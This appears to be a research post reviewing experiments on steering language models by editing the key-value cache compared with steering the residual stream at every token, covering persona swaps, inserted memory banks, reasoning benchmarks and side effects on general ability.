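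In *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation*, Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) made the new entries depend on the prompt. They trained a second model, the coprocessor, to read the original model's cache and produce extra vectors to append to it. The coprocessor started as a copy of Gemma-2 2B. It ran once, at the end of the prompt, and the original model then generated its answer as usual. With 64 vectors, accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems rose from 21.4% to 31.4%. With 32 vectors, it reached 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for trained entries that are the same for every prompt.

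The comparison suggests that fitting the entries to the prompt matters. But the coprocessor also adds a pass through a 2-billion-parameter model, so the gain doesn't come from insertion alone. The extra entries also helped less with later tokens, reducing perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3.9% for the next token and 1.2% for the 32nd.

Both methods depend on training. The experiments from 2026 take their entries from ordinary text instead.

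### Swapping one persona's cache for another's

Personas make a good test because a character description in the prompt seems to work through the cache. In *As X, Do Y*, Xu (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B-IT on 24 combinations of a persona and a task. With the description in the prompt, 16 of the 24 answers contained a word typical of the persona. When Xu subtracted the persona's effect from the last prompt token's residual stream at one layer, 15 answers still did. When Xu removed the description from the prompt, only one did. Xu concludes that later tokens get the persona by attending to the description, so changing one state at the end of the prompt can't remove it.

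In that case, replacing the cached entries ought to change the persona. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*. They had already found that the model largely undid additions to its residual stream at two late layers. Their system prompt described a dry, terse emergency nurse, and they tried to change the persona to Priya, an anxious and apologetic graduate of a coding bootcamp. In every test, the user asked why a sourdough starter had died.

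Sun and colleagues run the model with Priya's system prompt and save the cache at every step. They then start again with the nurse's prompt and, after each step, overwrite the cache with Priya's saved cache from the same step, either at all layers or within a band of layers. These conditions test the effect of intervening on the cache, but they aren't one-shot edits, because the overwriting is repeated after every step.

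Of the 13 configurations, one replaces the cached entries in all layers, six replace those in a band of layers, and two mix the nurse's entries with Priya's. The other four only rearrange the nurse's entries and, unlike the rest, do so once, after prefill. For each configuration, the model writes ten answers of 50 tokens.

Sun and colleagues count phrases typical of Priya, such as "bootcamp", "um" and "oh no". They measure lexical diversity as the number of different words divided by the total, so a low figure indicates repetition. They also compare the cached values with those from the two saved runs, subtracting the similarity to the nurse's values from the similarity to Priya's values. They check whether the residual stream at layer 28 is closer to the typical state for Priya (a positive score) or for the nurse (a negative score).

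| Layers replaced | Priya phrases per 100 words | Lexical diversity | Value alignment in replaced layers | Score at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.91 | −1.4 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | 0.89 | +3.8 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | 0.84 | +4.1 |
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 | 0.87–0.94 | +4.0 |

Replacing the cached entries in the early layers had almost no effect on the persona, and the 0.3 drops to zero under a stricter count. Replacing the middle layers produced many of Priya's phrases without much repetition. Replacing every layer produced the most phrases, but also loops such as "three months, three months, three months". Replacing the late layers produced the most repetitive text.

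Replacing entries in smaller bands of the middle layers had much less effect. The count was 0.5 phrases per 100 words for layers 9–12, 5.6 for layers 13–16 and 6.2 for layers 17–20. Mixing also weakened the effect more than one might expect. At layers 9–20, a mix of 25% Priya's entries and 75% the nurse's gave a count of 0.6, and an equal mix gave 3.2, a fifth of the count with full replacement. One possible reason is that mixing averages entries from two different texts, position by position, and the average may not be meaningful to the model.

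The four rearrangements either shuffled the nurse's entries or shifted them by one, three or five positions. The answers stayed fluent and on topic, with at most 0.3 Priya phrases per 100 words. The cache contained nothing from Priya, so the edits couldn't have transferred her persona, though Sun and colleagues describe the result as a shared failure to transfer it. If each key moved together with its value, the edit shouldn't have changed the model's output at all. Attention is a weighted sum, so the order of its terms doesn't matter, and a cached key's position is encoded in its rotation, not its storage location. The study's only one-shot edits therefore don't test whether a one-shot edit can change a persona.

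### Persona or borrowed words

Priya's saved cache holds the effect of her system prompt and also entries for the words the model wrote in that run. The nurse's run might therefore take on Priya's manner just by attending to her answer, much as it would if someone pasted that answer into the prompt.

To remove this confound, Sun and colleagues ran two caches side by side on the same words, with only the system prompt differing. At each step they replaced the nurse's entries with those that Priya's prompt had produced for the same word. The residual stream at layer 28 still moved towards Priya, except when they replaced only the early layers' entries, which again left it on the nurse's side. Replacing entries in layers 9–20 gave a score of +3.6, almost unchanged from +3.8. The score fell from +4.1 to +2.4 for the late layers and from +4.0 to +2.8 for all layers. Borrowed words therefore can't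 account for the whole internal shift, and they seem to account for little of it when the middle layers are replaced.

They seem to matter more for what the model writes. With whole-word matching, replacing all layers gave 21.8 phrases per 100 words in the main experiment but only 3.3 in the control. For layers 9–20, the count fell from 15.5 to 10.7, and the text also became more repetitive. Sun and colleagues point out that the control isn't perfect either, because the model wrote the shared text under the intervention. Words typical of Priya could enter that text and influence what followed.

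The control's all-layer result is also strange. If the edit had replaced the entire cache, it would have matched the cache that Priya's prompt and the shared words normally produce, and the model should have written ordinary text in her voice. Instead, the model wrote repetitive text with few of her phrases. Perhaps the edit left the entries for the nurse's system prompt in place, or the position numbers went wrong because the two system prompts differ in length. Either problem would make the all-layer results harder to interpret.

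### Why similar internal states produced different text

Sun and colleagues' main conclusion is that internal similarity to a persona doesn't predict how the model will write. The value alignment scores are weak support for this, because they are high by construction. The replaced entries are Priya's own, so their similarity to hers is exactly 1, and the score measures only how much the two saved runs differed.

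The scores at layer 28 are better evidence because they measure how the model responded to the edit. Replacing the middle layers, the late layers or all layers gave scores within 0.3 of one another, but lexical diversity ranged from 0.39 to 0.77. A likely reason is that the score uses only ten directions in the residual stream, which Sun and colleagues chose because they separate personas. A state can therefore score as similar to Priya's even if the model has lost track of what it has already written.

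Replacing all layers would cause that kind of loss. Each step replaces the model's own earlier words in the cache with words from the saved run. The model then has access to its latest word but not to the ones before it, so it has no record of having just written "three months". Replacing only the middle layers leaves the model's own words in the others. But this can't be the full explanation, because replacing only the late layers produced even more repetition, and so did the control, where both caches held the same words. Sun and colleagues leave the cause open.

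Counting phrases is also a poor way to measure a persona. Most of the phrases counted for Priya are hesitations and apologies, which damaged text may contain for other reasons. "Three months" is on the list too, so text that keeps repeating it scores higher. In a smaller check with longer answers, unedited text in Priya's voice had 17.5 listed phrases per 100 words over the first 40 words, and text with all layers replaced had 28.3. The edited text presumably scored higher because it repeated itself, not because it expressed the persona better.

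Sun and colleagues accept this and don't claim to have controlled the persona's behaviour. They tried to build a better test around a fluent character, but stopped before collecting human judgements because simple features such as length still revealed the answer. Their results also come from one model, one question and one pair of personas, chosen because they were unusually far apart. The difference between layer bands is large enough to take seriously, but it needs repeating with other personas.

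### Inserting text as a bank of entries

Inserting entries avoids some of these problems because the conversation's own cache stays intact. Memory Inception, by Liu and colleagues (not the group that built the coprocessor), takes this approach. They place a short text, such as a description of an assertive person, inside several templates, including one that presents it as a hidden note. They run each version through the model and keep the residual vectors for the description's tokens. At a selected layer, the model's own matrices turn these vectors into keys and values. The resulting bank of entries has 474 to 498 slots for the target description in the published examples. Because the keys carry no positional rotation, the bank doesn't get further from new tokens as the conversation grows.

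A selection step decides which layers and heads can attend to the bank. It uses a set of calibration prompts, along with a reference bank built from an opposite description. For each head, it calculates how much better the query matches its best slot in the target bank than its best slot in the reference bank:

$$\text{score} = \max_j \frac{q \cdot k_j^+}{\sqrt d} - \max_j \frac{q \cdot k_j^-}{\sqrt d}.$$

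The method keeps the highest-scoring heads in each layer, then the highest-scoring layers, and uses the same selection for all later tests. In models where several heads share keys and values, it selects the whole group. The score shows where the model's queries distinguish the two descriptions, but not whether attending to the bank there improves the answer.

At a selected head, the bank and the conversation compete as blocks, and an adjustable gain $c$ can favour the bank. If $B$ and $C$ are the average exponentiated scores in the bank and the conversation, the bank's share of the attention is

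$$\pi = \frac{e^c B}{e^c B + C}.$$

If both blocks match the query equally well, a gain of 2.3 raises the bank's share from 50% to 91%. Liu and colleagues measured a 91% share in the selected heads in two of their examples. When there is also a reference bank, the gains depend on which of the two descriptions the current query matches better.

The bank's contents stay fixed, but the method recalculates their weight at every step, so this isn't quite a one-shot edit. On Qwen3, the software approximates the conversation's score instead of calculating it from every token, so the relative weights of the blocks are only approximate.

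### Personality tests against prompting and CAA

Liu and colleagues tried to raise each of the "Big Five" personality traits in Llama 3.1 8B and in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. Each model rated itself from 1 to 5 on each item of a 50-item questionnaire. To penalize side effects, they subtracted the average change in the four other traits from the change in the intended one. The table gives averages over the five traits.

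| Model | Method | Intended change | Change in other traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 1.10 | 0.455 | 0.645 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAA | 0.30 | 0.115 | 0.185 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inserted bank | 0.98 | 0.205 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Prompt | 0.88 | 0.525 | 0.355 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | CAA | 0.20 | 0.085 | 0.115 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Inserted bank | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.270 |

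On Llama, the bank changed the intended trait almost as much as the prompt did, with less than half the side effects. On Qwen3, the bank was also more selective than the prompt, but its effect was less than half as strong, and the prompt did better overall. CAA had the fewest side effects on both models, mainly because it changed very little.

Results differed widely between traits, which the averages don't show. The bank had the best score in five of the ten combinations of model and trait, the prompt in four and CAA in one. The bank failed most clearly on extraversion, where it scored 0.15 on Llama and 0.05 on Qwen3, compared with 1.55 and 0.90 for the prompt. The prompt also led on neuroticism for both models, though by less than 0.1. On Qwen3, CAA did slightly better than the bank on conscientiousness (0.025 against −0.05).

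Such small margins mean little because each trait has about ten items, so a one-point change on one item shifts the trait's average by 0.1. A few of the published changes for CAA on Qwen3 are also inconsistent with the scores listed next to them, by 0.1 or 0.2.

Questionnaire answers may not reflect how a model writes, so Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the traits in the models' free-text responses. On Qwen3, the bank raised the intended trait by an average of 1.47 points and the prompt raised it by 1.00, while CAA lowered it by 0.07. On Llama, the prompt raised it slightly more than the bank did, by 0.36 points compared with 0.32, and CAA raised it by 0.11.

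Their adjusted score for free text, which again subtracts changes in other traits, is harder to interpret. By definition, an unsteered model should have no such changes, yet the published figures are 0.98 for unsteered Llama and 0.81 for unsteered Qwen3, so the measure must include something besides the effect of steering. On this score, the bank and the prompt each led in five of the ten combinations. The bank again scored below the prompt on extraversion in both models, and it scored below both the prompt and CAA on openness in Llama. The Qwen3 trait scores come in steps of one sixth, which suggests only six answers per trait.

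The bank therefore seems clearly more effective than this version of CAA, but its advantage over a prompt depends on the model and the trait. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the bank harmed Qwen3's general performance. Accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from about 97% to between 94% and 96%, and in most cases a prompt caused a similar drop. On MMLU, the bank changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, while a prompt for an anxious style lowered it from 76.8% to 70.6%.

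### Advice for physics and mathematics problems

A bank can also hold advice that would be hard to compress into a single steering vector. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to use a few solved problems in each subject to write short guides that left out the problems' text, numbers and answers. In a guide for quantum mechanics, for instance, the first step is to decide whether a question concerns allowed states, change over time or measurement results. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the guides either as a prompt or as a bank. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, with human review for HARDMath.

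| Test | No advice | Prompt | Inserted bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYSICS, thinking mode off | 67.5% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| PHYSICS, thinking mode on | 80.3% | 81.2% | 82.9% |
| HARDMath, thinking mode on | 60.8% | 67.3% | 63.8% |

PHYSICS contains university-level problems in six subjects, each tested with thinking mode on and off, which gives 12 comparisons. The bank had the best score in ten of them. It scored lower than the prompt in classical mechanics with thinking mode off (68.2% against 69.4%). In optics with thinking mode on, it scored 83.0%, below both the prompt (83.2%) and the model without advice (85.0%). If the bank and the prompt were equally good and the 12 comparisons were independent, the bank would score higher in at least ten of them about 2% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because both modes use the same subjects and advice, but this is still reasonable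 evidence of a small advantage.

In the paper's results, the prompt did better on HARDMath, a test of applied mathematics, which contradicts the abstract's claim that Memory Inception outperforms prompting on both benchmarks. The bank's best result relative to the prompt was on differential equations, where it scored 25.9% of the available points against 20.4%. It did much worse than the prompt at finding the roots of polynomials (23.8% against 34.9%). On one set of Laplace integrals it scored 73.3%, below both the prompt's 96.7% and the 83.3% the model scored without advice. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompting works better when the exact wording of the advice matters.

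### How much storage a bank saves

Text in the prompt takes up cache space at every layer, whereas a bank needs space only at the selected ones. For a model with $L$ layers and a reminder of $T$ tokens, compared with a bank of $S$ slots at $L_{\text{sel}}$ layers, the saving is

$$\frac{L\,T}{L_{\text{sel}}\,S}.$$

If the bank has as many slots as the reminder has tokens, using only five of Qwen3's 48 layers reduces the number of cached entries by a factor of 9.6. But the templates add slots, so a bank could take up more space than a short reminder kept in the prompt. A bank of 498 slots at six layers holds 2,988 entries, while a 50-token reminder in the prompt of a 48-layer model needs only 2,400.

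Liu and colleagues report memory savings of 6.4 times in a long-context test on Llama, 63 to 74 times on HARDMath and 60 to 118 times on PHYSICS. They calculated these figures rather than measuring memory in use. Using fewer layers can't alone explain the larger figures, because a bank with one slot per token would save at most 48 times even at a single layer. They attribute the rest to compressing the text into fewer slots. But their method of building banks keeps a slot for each token of the description and adds more from the templates, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation and makes the smaller savings easier to believe.

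### Which layers matter

Both designs favour the middle layers of the model, but the evidence from Sun and colleagues is stronger because they compared bands of layers. Layers 9–20 of Llama's 32 gave the best combination of persona phrases and varied text. That band has 12 layers and the early band has only eight, so its size may have helped. But size can't explain its advantage over the late band, which has 11.

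In two published examples, Memory Inception selected every second layer from 12 to 22, in the middle of Llama and slightly before the middle of Qwen3. Liu and colleagues never compared the selected layers with other layers holding the same bank, and they list a full test of which layers to use, and how many, as unfinished. They did vary the number of layers on Qwen3. One layer was enough to make the model somewhat more agreeable, which it already tended to be, but making it more neurotic, against its usual manner, took ten or more. The number of layers an edit needs probably depends on how much it has to change the model's usual behavior.

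Pustovit also found that adding vectors to the middle third of layers was enough to change coding style. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports a preliminary test on Qwen3-32B that is closer to a one-shot replacement than Sun and colleagues' main conditions. Altering existing cache entries at layers 32–47 of 64, only for words the assistant had already written, changed the persona of the next reply. *KVComm* (2025) passes one model's cached entries to another. Passing entries from selected layers worked about as well as giving the second model the full text, and the best selections weren't always adjacent layers.

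Replacing entries in the early layers had a weak effect, whereas in residual steering, adding a vector for weddings worked even at the first layer. A residual edit also changes the entries in the layers above it. When Sun and colleagues replaced entries at layers 1–8, the nurse's entries in the layers above were unchanged, so the persona could still influence later tokens through them.

The results for the late layers are harder to explain. Pustovit's edits there had almost no effect, while Sun and colleagues' replacements changed the text drastically and mostly damaged it. One possible reason is that Pustovit added a moderate vector to the values once, whereas Sun and colleagues replaced both keys and values after every step. A late layer also has few layers above it to turn new information into a coherent plan for the answer, so strong edits there may mainly make particular words more likely.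 That would fit the many Priya phrases and heavy repetition, but a fair test would require the same one-time edit at each band of layers in turn.

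## Comparisons with steering the residual stream at every token

Supporters of one-shot cache edits say the edits are easier to tune than steering the residual stream at every token, degrade the output less and use less compute. Few experiments compare the two methods directly. Some of the most useful evidence comes from a third method, which steers the residual stream but stops after the prompt or the first few generated tokens. The table shows how the two main methods differ.

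| | One-shot cache edit | Repeated residual steering |
|---|---|---|
| When the operator intervenes | Once, between prefill and decoding | At every generated token |
| Positions | One prompt token, or many | Each new token |
| Layers | Often all, sometimes only the middle ones | Usually one, near the middle |
| Direct effect on a later token | Depends on its attention to the edited entries | The same vector for every token |
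| Extra work during decoding | None | One vector addition per token |
| How to stop it | Subtract the vector or restore a saved copy | Stop adding the vector |

Both methods are easy to stop, but stopping does not return the model to the state it would have been in without steering. Both alter the cache entries of tokens generated while they are active, and those entries remain afterwards. Recomputing the cache from the text removes these alterations, but the text itself still reflects the steering.

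### Accuracy on the reasoning benchmarks

Belitsky and colleagues ran CAA on the same six models and four benchmarks as cache steering, with greedy decoding. Cache steering scored higher in 19 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs, which they describe as "almost all cases". The table shows the average change in accuracy from the unsteered model, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | CAA | Cache steering | Cache steering higher in |
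|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +0.7 | +2.6 | 5 of 6 |
| PIQA | +0.4 | +1.6 | 5 of 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | −0.5 | +1.0 | 6 of 6 |
| GSM8K | +0.6 | +0.1 | 3 of 6 |
| All four | +0.3 | +1.3 | 19 of 24 |

Cache steering beats CAA too often for chance to explain, but its average lead is only 1.1 points. The difference ranges from a 5-point lead with the 3-billion-parameter Llama on ARC-Challenge to a deficit of almost 6 points with Qwen2 on GSM8K. The Qwen2 result counts against cache steering because CAA raised the model's score to 23.8%, most of the way to the score it got with the step-by-step prompt, while cache steering barely changed it.

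Everywhere else, CAA had almost no effect. It beat the unsteered model in only 11 of the 24 pairings, and without Qwen2 on GSM8K its average change is almost exactly zero. So the comparison mostly shows that cache steering beats a version of CAA that didn't work. CAA may have failed to make the models reason, or made them reason without improving their answers. Answer lengths would help distinguish these explanations, but Belitsky and colleagues report them only for the unsteered model, the prompt and cache steering.

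They say they made their best effort at a fair comparison, and some of the setup supports this. Both methods used vectors from the last token of the same kind of prompts, and both had a grid search. But they tuned more settings for cache steering. For CAA, they fixed the number of prompt pairs at 200 and the number of solved examples at five, then tried three strengths (0.5, 1 and 3) at three to seven middle layers. For cache steering, they also tuned the number of pairs and examples. In their own sweep on the small Llama, changing the number of examples moved accuracy by as much as 3.4 points, three times cache steering's average lead over CAA.

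Another difference is that CAA changed one layer and cache steering changed all of them. Adding vectors at every layer might not have made CAA a stronger baseline, though. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which tries to make activation steering imitate the effect of a prompt, warns that intervening at all layers might add noise that spreads through the rest of the computation. A cache edit can more easily benefit from the extra layers, so it seems fair to let it use them. The comparison still lacks a control for the size of the effect. An experimenter could tune both methods until they lengthened the answers equally, and then compare accuracy and repetition.

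The scoring also hides some of CAA's failures. Belitsky and colleagues say that when they had to force a choice among the valid labels, the preceding text was often meaningless, especially with CAA. To avoid giving such text credit, they discarded results where accuracy was much lower before this step than after it. This is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it removes the runs that would show how often CAA breaks down.

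These results support a small accuracy advantage for cache steering over a lightly tuned baseline on multiple-choice questions. They don't show that one edit is better than repeated steering in general. In the concept test by Bao and colleagues, untuned cache steering did far worse than a trained vector applied at every token.

### Sensitivity to tuning

Belitsky and colleagues claim that cache steering tolerates changes in its settings, whereas small changes in CAA's coefficient can ruin the output. They support the first claim with the sweep in which accuracy never changed by more than a few points, and the second with a plot of the grid search results for the same small Llama on a smaller part of ARC-Challenge.

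The two plots are a poor basis for comparing the methods. The CAA search varied the layer and the strength together, while the cache sweep changed one setting at a time. Scores on a smaller set of questions also vary more by chance (with 100 questions, the standard error would be about 5 points). The coefficients are on different scales too, because attention weights scale down a cache edit but not CAA. A wide range of safe coefficients is therefore not evidence of stability by itself.

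A better measure is the ratio of the strength at which a method breaks the text to the strength at which it first works. A small pilot by Sun and colleagues gives a rough figure for residual steering. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they added the difference between the terse nurse and another persona at every step, multiplied by 1, 2, 4 or 8. At 1, the model still sounded like the nurse. At 2, it wrote fluently in the new persona, and at 4 it kept repeating words such as "totally". All three personas showed the same pattern. This suggests a working range of less than a factor of four, but the evidence is thin because the pilot had one answer per setting and saved only the first 120 characters of each.

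Pustovit's value edits had a somewhat wider range of usable strengths on Llama, where the strongest edit that left all the code valid was six times as strong as the weakest that changed the coding style. On Qwen, they failed as abruptly as residual steering did in the pilot, and the model began losing facts at an even lower strength. Value edits may work over a slightly wider range of strengths, but the tasks are too different to support a stronger conclusion.

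### How much of the unreliability comes from the vector

Residual steering has a reputation for being unreliable, and Belitsky and colleagues cite several papers as evidence, including the 2025 study *Steering Off Course*. But a steering method can fail because it applies its vector too often or because the vector is bad, and these two causes have different implications for cache edits.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* provides a useful test because it changes the vector but not the schedule. Its method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), also adds a single vector at one layer to every generated token, but first filters the vector, keeping directions in which examples of the target concept vary and removing those in which examples of other concepts vary too.

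On AxBench, the concept benchmark that Bao and colleagues also used, Gemma-2 9B scored 0.48 with CAA and 0.84 with CCS. Both methods could use the same set of steering strengths. Across three models, CCS beat plain difference-of-means steering by 75% to 151%. Prompting did better than either method, scoring 1.03 on Gemma.

A further experiment shows that an ordinary, unfiltered vector can pick up the topic of its training examples. For ten concepts, the researchers built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The unfiltered vector then pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its score fell by 46%. The CCS vector had a similarity of 0.07, and its score fell by 12%.

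Cache steering has the same weakness, since Pustovit and Belitsky et al. both use unfiltered differences. If their examples share an irrelevant feature, the edit will add that feature to the cache. Filtering might improve cache edits as much as it improves residual steering, though nobody seems to have tried it.

An operator can also solve the problem of choosing a strength without changing which tokens are steered. Bao and colleagues point out that finding a suitable strength for a trained vector usually takes hundreds of sample responses. They train the strength together with the direction, which removes this search for both prompt-only and every-token steering. They still have to tune the training procedure, but only once per layer of a model.

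I think cache edits might work over a wider range of tuning settings than CAA, but nobody has compared the ranges when both methods have an equal effect. I also think much of what makes CAA hard to use is unrelated to steering at every token.

### The reset measurement

Sun and colleagues turned to the cache because steering the residual stream seemed not to last. At each step, they measured how far Llama's state was from the typical state for Priya, the anxious bootcamp graduate, and added a correction in her direction at layer 24 or 28. They then compared the correction with the change from the corrected state to the next token's state at the same layer, before any new correction. If $h_t$ is the state before the correction and $f_t$ is the correction, the change and its relative size are

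$$\Delta_t = h_{t+1} - (h_t + f_t), \qquad R_t = \frac{\lVert \Delta_t \rVert}{\lVert f_t \rVert}.$$

With their main controller, the average ratio was between 0.98 and 1.00. The change pointed away from Priya at every step, with a cosine of −0.90 to −0.93. They conclude that the model restores its original state after each push, which they call "reset dynamics".

But most of this result follows from how a transformer works. A correction after layer 28 changes cached entries only in the layers above, so it can affect the next token's state at layer 28 only through the word the model writes. The next token therefore starts without the correction, whether or not anything in the model counteracts it.

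Rearranging the definition gives

$$\Delta_t = (h_{t+1} - h_t) - f_t.$$

The first part is the ordinary difference between the states of two neighbouring tokens. If this has length $n$ and is at right angles to a correction of length $f$, then

$$R_t = \sqrt{1 + n^2/f^2}, \qquad \cos(\Delta_t, f_t) = -\frac{1}{R_t}.$$

A large correction therefore automatically produces a ratio near 1 and a cosine near −1, and the data fit this well. Sun and colleagues also tested a weaker controller with corrections of length 4.0 and a ratio of 1.64, which implies that $n$ is about 5.2. For a correction of length 35.5, the largest in the main test, the formulas then predict a ratio of 1.01 and a cosine of −0.99. The measured ratio was 0.98, and the average cosine with the correction was −0.98 in one run that they examined step by step.

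Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They let the model see only the previous word of its own answer, and then none of it. The text became incoherent, but the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.00. A force that restored the persona from the context should have weakened when most of the context was removed, whereas a subtraction built into the measurement would not.

The measurement is still relevant to the claim that repeated steering amplifies itself, because it illustrates that pushes don't accumulate from token to token in the residual stream of the steered layer. But a 32-layer model has only a few layers above 24 and 28, so there was little opportunity for effects to carry forward through the cache.

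A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that steering fails. In the pilot with a fixed direction, a push of about 24 units at every step made the model write fluently as Priya, while the controller's larger push of 35.5 units left many of the nurse's phrases in place. Sun and colleagues list four differences between the two setups, including the direction of the push and the method of picking words, but they can't say which one matters. The reset measurement isn't evidence that cache edits work better.

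### Altered entries that accumulate

Repeated steering causes cache contamination, which might harm long conversations. Sun and colleagues credit the term to a 2026 study by Diancheng Kang and others, *Prompt-Activation Duality*, which identifies contamination as one way residual steering fails over several turns. It proposes a gated attention-delta method (GCAD) to keep such conversations coherent. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, group the study with attempts to connect steering to prompting, and describe its interventions as following a prompt's contributions to attention.

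*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes tests on 20-turn conversations, which give some evidence of how serious the problem is. Qwen3-8B was steered toward one of five concepts while it answered a first question and then follow-ups that made sense only given the earlier turns. With every steering method, the altered entries stayed in the cache throughout. The table shows the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept.

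| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, which rescales activations at several layers | 52% | 37% |
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt, no steering | 91% | 71% |

CAA's replies fell into repetitive loops, which is consistent with contamination, but CAA already failed on almost two-thirds of first-turn replies, before the cache held any earlier steered reply. CCS also left altered entries at every generated position, and it still did well after 20 turns. The prompted model lost 20 points with no steered entries, so long conversations cause some of the decline by themselves.

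Contamination can therefore be harmless for a long time if the vector is good, but it probably worsens the effects of a bad one, because later tokens can attend to both the repetitive text and the distorted entries. The 20-turn test didn't isolate contamination's contribution. That would require recomputing the cache from the plain text before each turn, while still steering the new tokens, and checking whether CAA recovered.

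One-shot edits differ from steering at every token mainly in how many positions the operator alters. With replies of up to 300 tokens, 20 turns of repeated steering can put the vector into as many as 6,000 positions, while Belitsky and colleagues alter one. Later tokens pick up and store traces of that edit, but the edit itself doesn't grow, and its share of the context usually shrinks. Contamination that builds up with every token is therefore much less of a danger. A single bad edit can still start a loop, as the repeated "Strategy:" showed, and removing the edit from the cache won't remove repetition already in the text.

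### Steering the prompt and then stopping

The comparisons so far change the steering vector, the layers and how often steering is applied, all at once. A cleaner test is to steer the residual stream in every condition and vary only the token at which steering stops. If steering only the prompt is enough, most of the steering at later tokens is unnecessary.

Bao and colleagues trained vectors for steering the prompt alone and for steering the prompt and every generated token. In their concept test on Qwen2.5-32B, the prompt-only vector scored higher (1.049 against 0.919), so reapplying the vector during generation wasn't necessary. The ranking may depend on the training, since they describe the prompt-only version as better when trained properly.

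Zhu and Zhu tested the same idea with ordinary difference-of-means vectors. Their method, Prefix Steering, steers either the last prompt token alone or that token and a few after it. They compared one-token and five-token versions with steering throughout, on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion.

The comparisons used five tasks. Three concerned sentiment, politeness and the refusal of harmful requests. The other two asked for the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box or in plain text. General ability was also measured, with either MMLU-Pro, a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning, or accuracy on the mathematics problems.

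Steering for only a few tokens often kept much of the effect of steering at every token and did less harm to general ability. On OLMo 3 7B, steering for more tokens made the model somewhat safer on harmful requests, but each gain in safety came with a further loss of ability. Steering for one token usually preserved the most ability, while steering for five gave more control. Zhu and Zhu also tried steering that fades over time or adjusts its own strength. Some of these schedules gave stronger control, but none was consistently better on both control and ability.

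Their search over strengths may favour the short versions. For ordinary steering, they tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. If steering at every token works only within a narrow range, as in the pilot by Sun and colleagues, steps of a factor of ten could easily miss the best setting. However, they also tried five evenly spaced angles with COAST, a method that turns the activation to a chosen angle from the steering direction without changing its length. The results were broadly similar, so the coarse search is unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

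Steering the last prompt token differs slightly from editing its cache entry. The steering vector directly affects the first word of the answer, whereas a cache edit needs an appended token to affect that word. In one example from Zhu and Zhu, the steered model begins its reply with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse. The refusal might continue because of the altered cache or just because the reply began that way.

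Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether the effect persists through the cache or through the text already generated. One could test this by steering the last prompt token, replacing the first generated word with the one the unsteered model would have written, and checking whether the effect survives. The cache is a more plausible explanation in the formatting tasks, because the steered behaviour appears only after the model has worked through a problem. But even there, small differences in the earlier text could carry the effect.

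### Why one position can do the work of several

Zhu and Zhu give a partial explanation of why such brief steering can work. Take one head and one query, and ask how an existing token could replace an extra prompt token. Let $w_n$ and $w_p$ be the exponentiated attention scores of the existing token and the prompt token, and $v_n$ and $v_p$ their values. The head's output stays the same without the prompt token if the existing token's score and value become

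$$w^* = w_n + w_p, \qquad v^* = \frac{w_n v_n + w_p v_p}{w_n + w_p}.$$

For example, with $w_n = 1$ and $w_p = 3$, the existing token must have four times its old weight, and three-quarters of its new value must come from the prompt token.

A residual vector changes the key and the value together, so an exact match requires a direction that changes the token's score but not its value. A direct cache edit doesn't need such a direction because it can set the key and the value separately. In this respect, the argument applies even better to cache edits than to residual steering, for which it was written.

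The match is exact only for some queries. For other queries, $w_n$ and $w_p$ change, so the edited token is no longer the right mixture. Zhu and Zhu show that the error grows at most in proportion to how far the new query moves in certain directions. Longer prompts and more steered tokens both add such directions, and in tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error tended to grow with both. A single prompt word should therefore be easier to replace with one edit than a long instruction. The result covers only one layer, not free generation by the whole model.

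They also work out how strong a single edit must be to replace a weaker one at many positions. If $\lambda$ is the strength at each position in a set $S$, the matching strength at position $j$ alone is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$ before steering. Suppose the strength is 0.1 at 128 positions that together receive 40% of a head's attention, and the last prompt token receives 8%. A single edit there needs a strength of 0.5. The formula is exact if the vector changes only values, and less accurate the more it changes attention scores. On 100 harmful requests, the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of those tested.

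An operator shouldn't necessarily use the strength at which a single edit matches steering at every token, because a perfect match would presumably reproduce the side effects too. The advantage of stopping early must come from differences between the two methods, such as the weaker push on later tokens. The matching strength also depends on attention and changes as the text grows, so one fixed edit can't keep matching a method that adds the vector to every new token.

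### Side effects at equal control

Zhu and Zhu provide the best evidence that intervening less often reduces side effects, because they compare control and general ability together. Bao and colleagues, using trained vectors, similarly report that prompt-only steering gives a better balance between general ability and resistance to attempts to suppress the concept.

Much of this probably applies to one-shot cache edits too, since they don't steer later tokens directly either, but the evidence is indirect. Belitsky and colleagues don't test whether steering towards reasoning, with either cache steering or CAA, damages unrelated abilities. In the personality tests by Liu and colleagues, CAA had the fewest side effects, though mainly because it had little effect at all.

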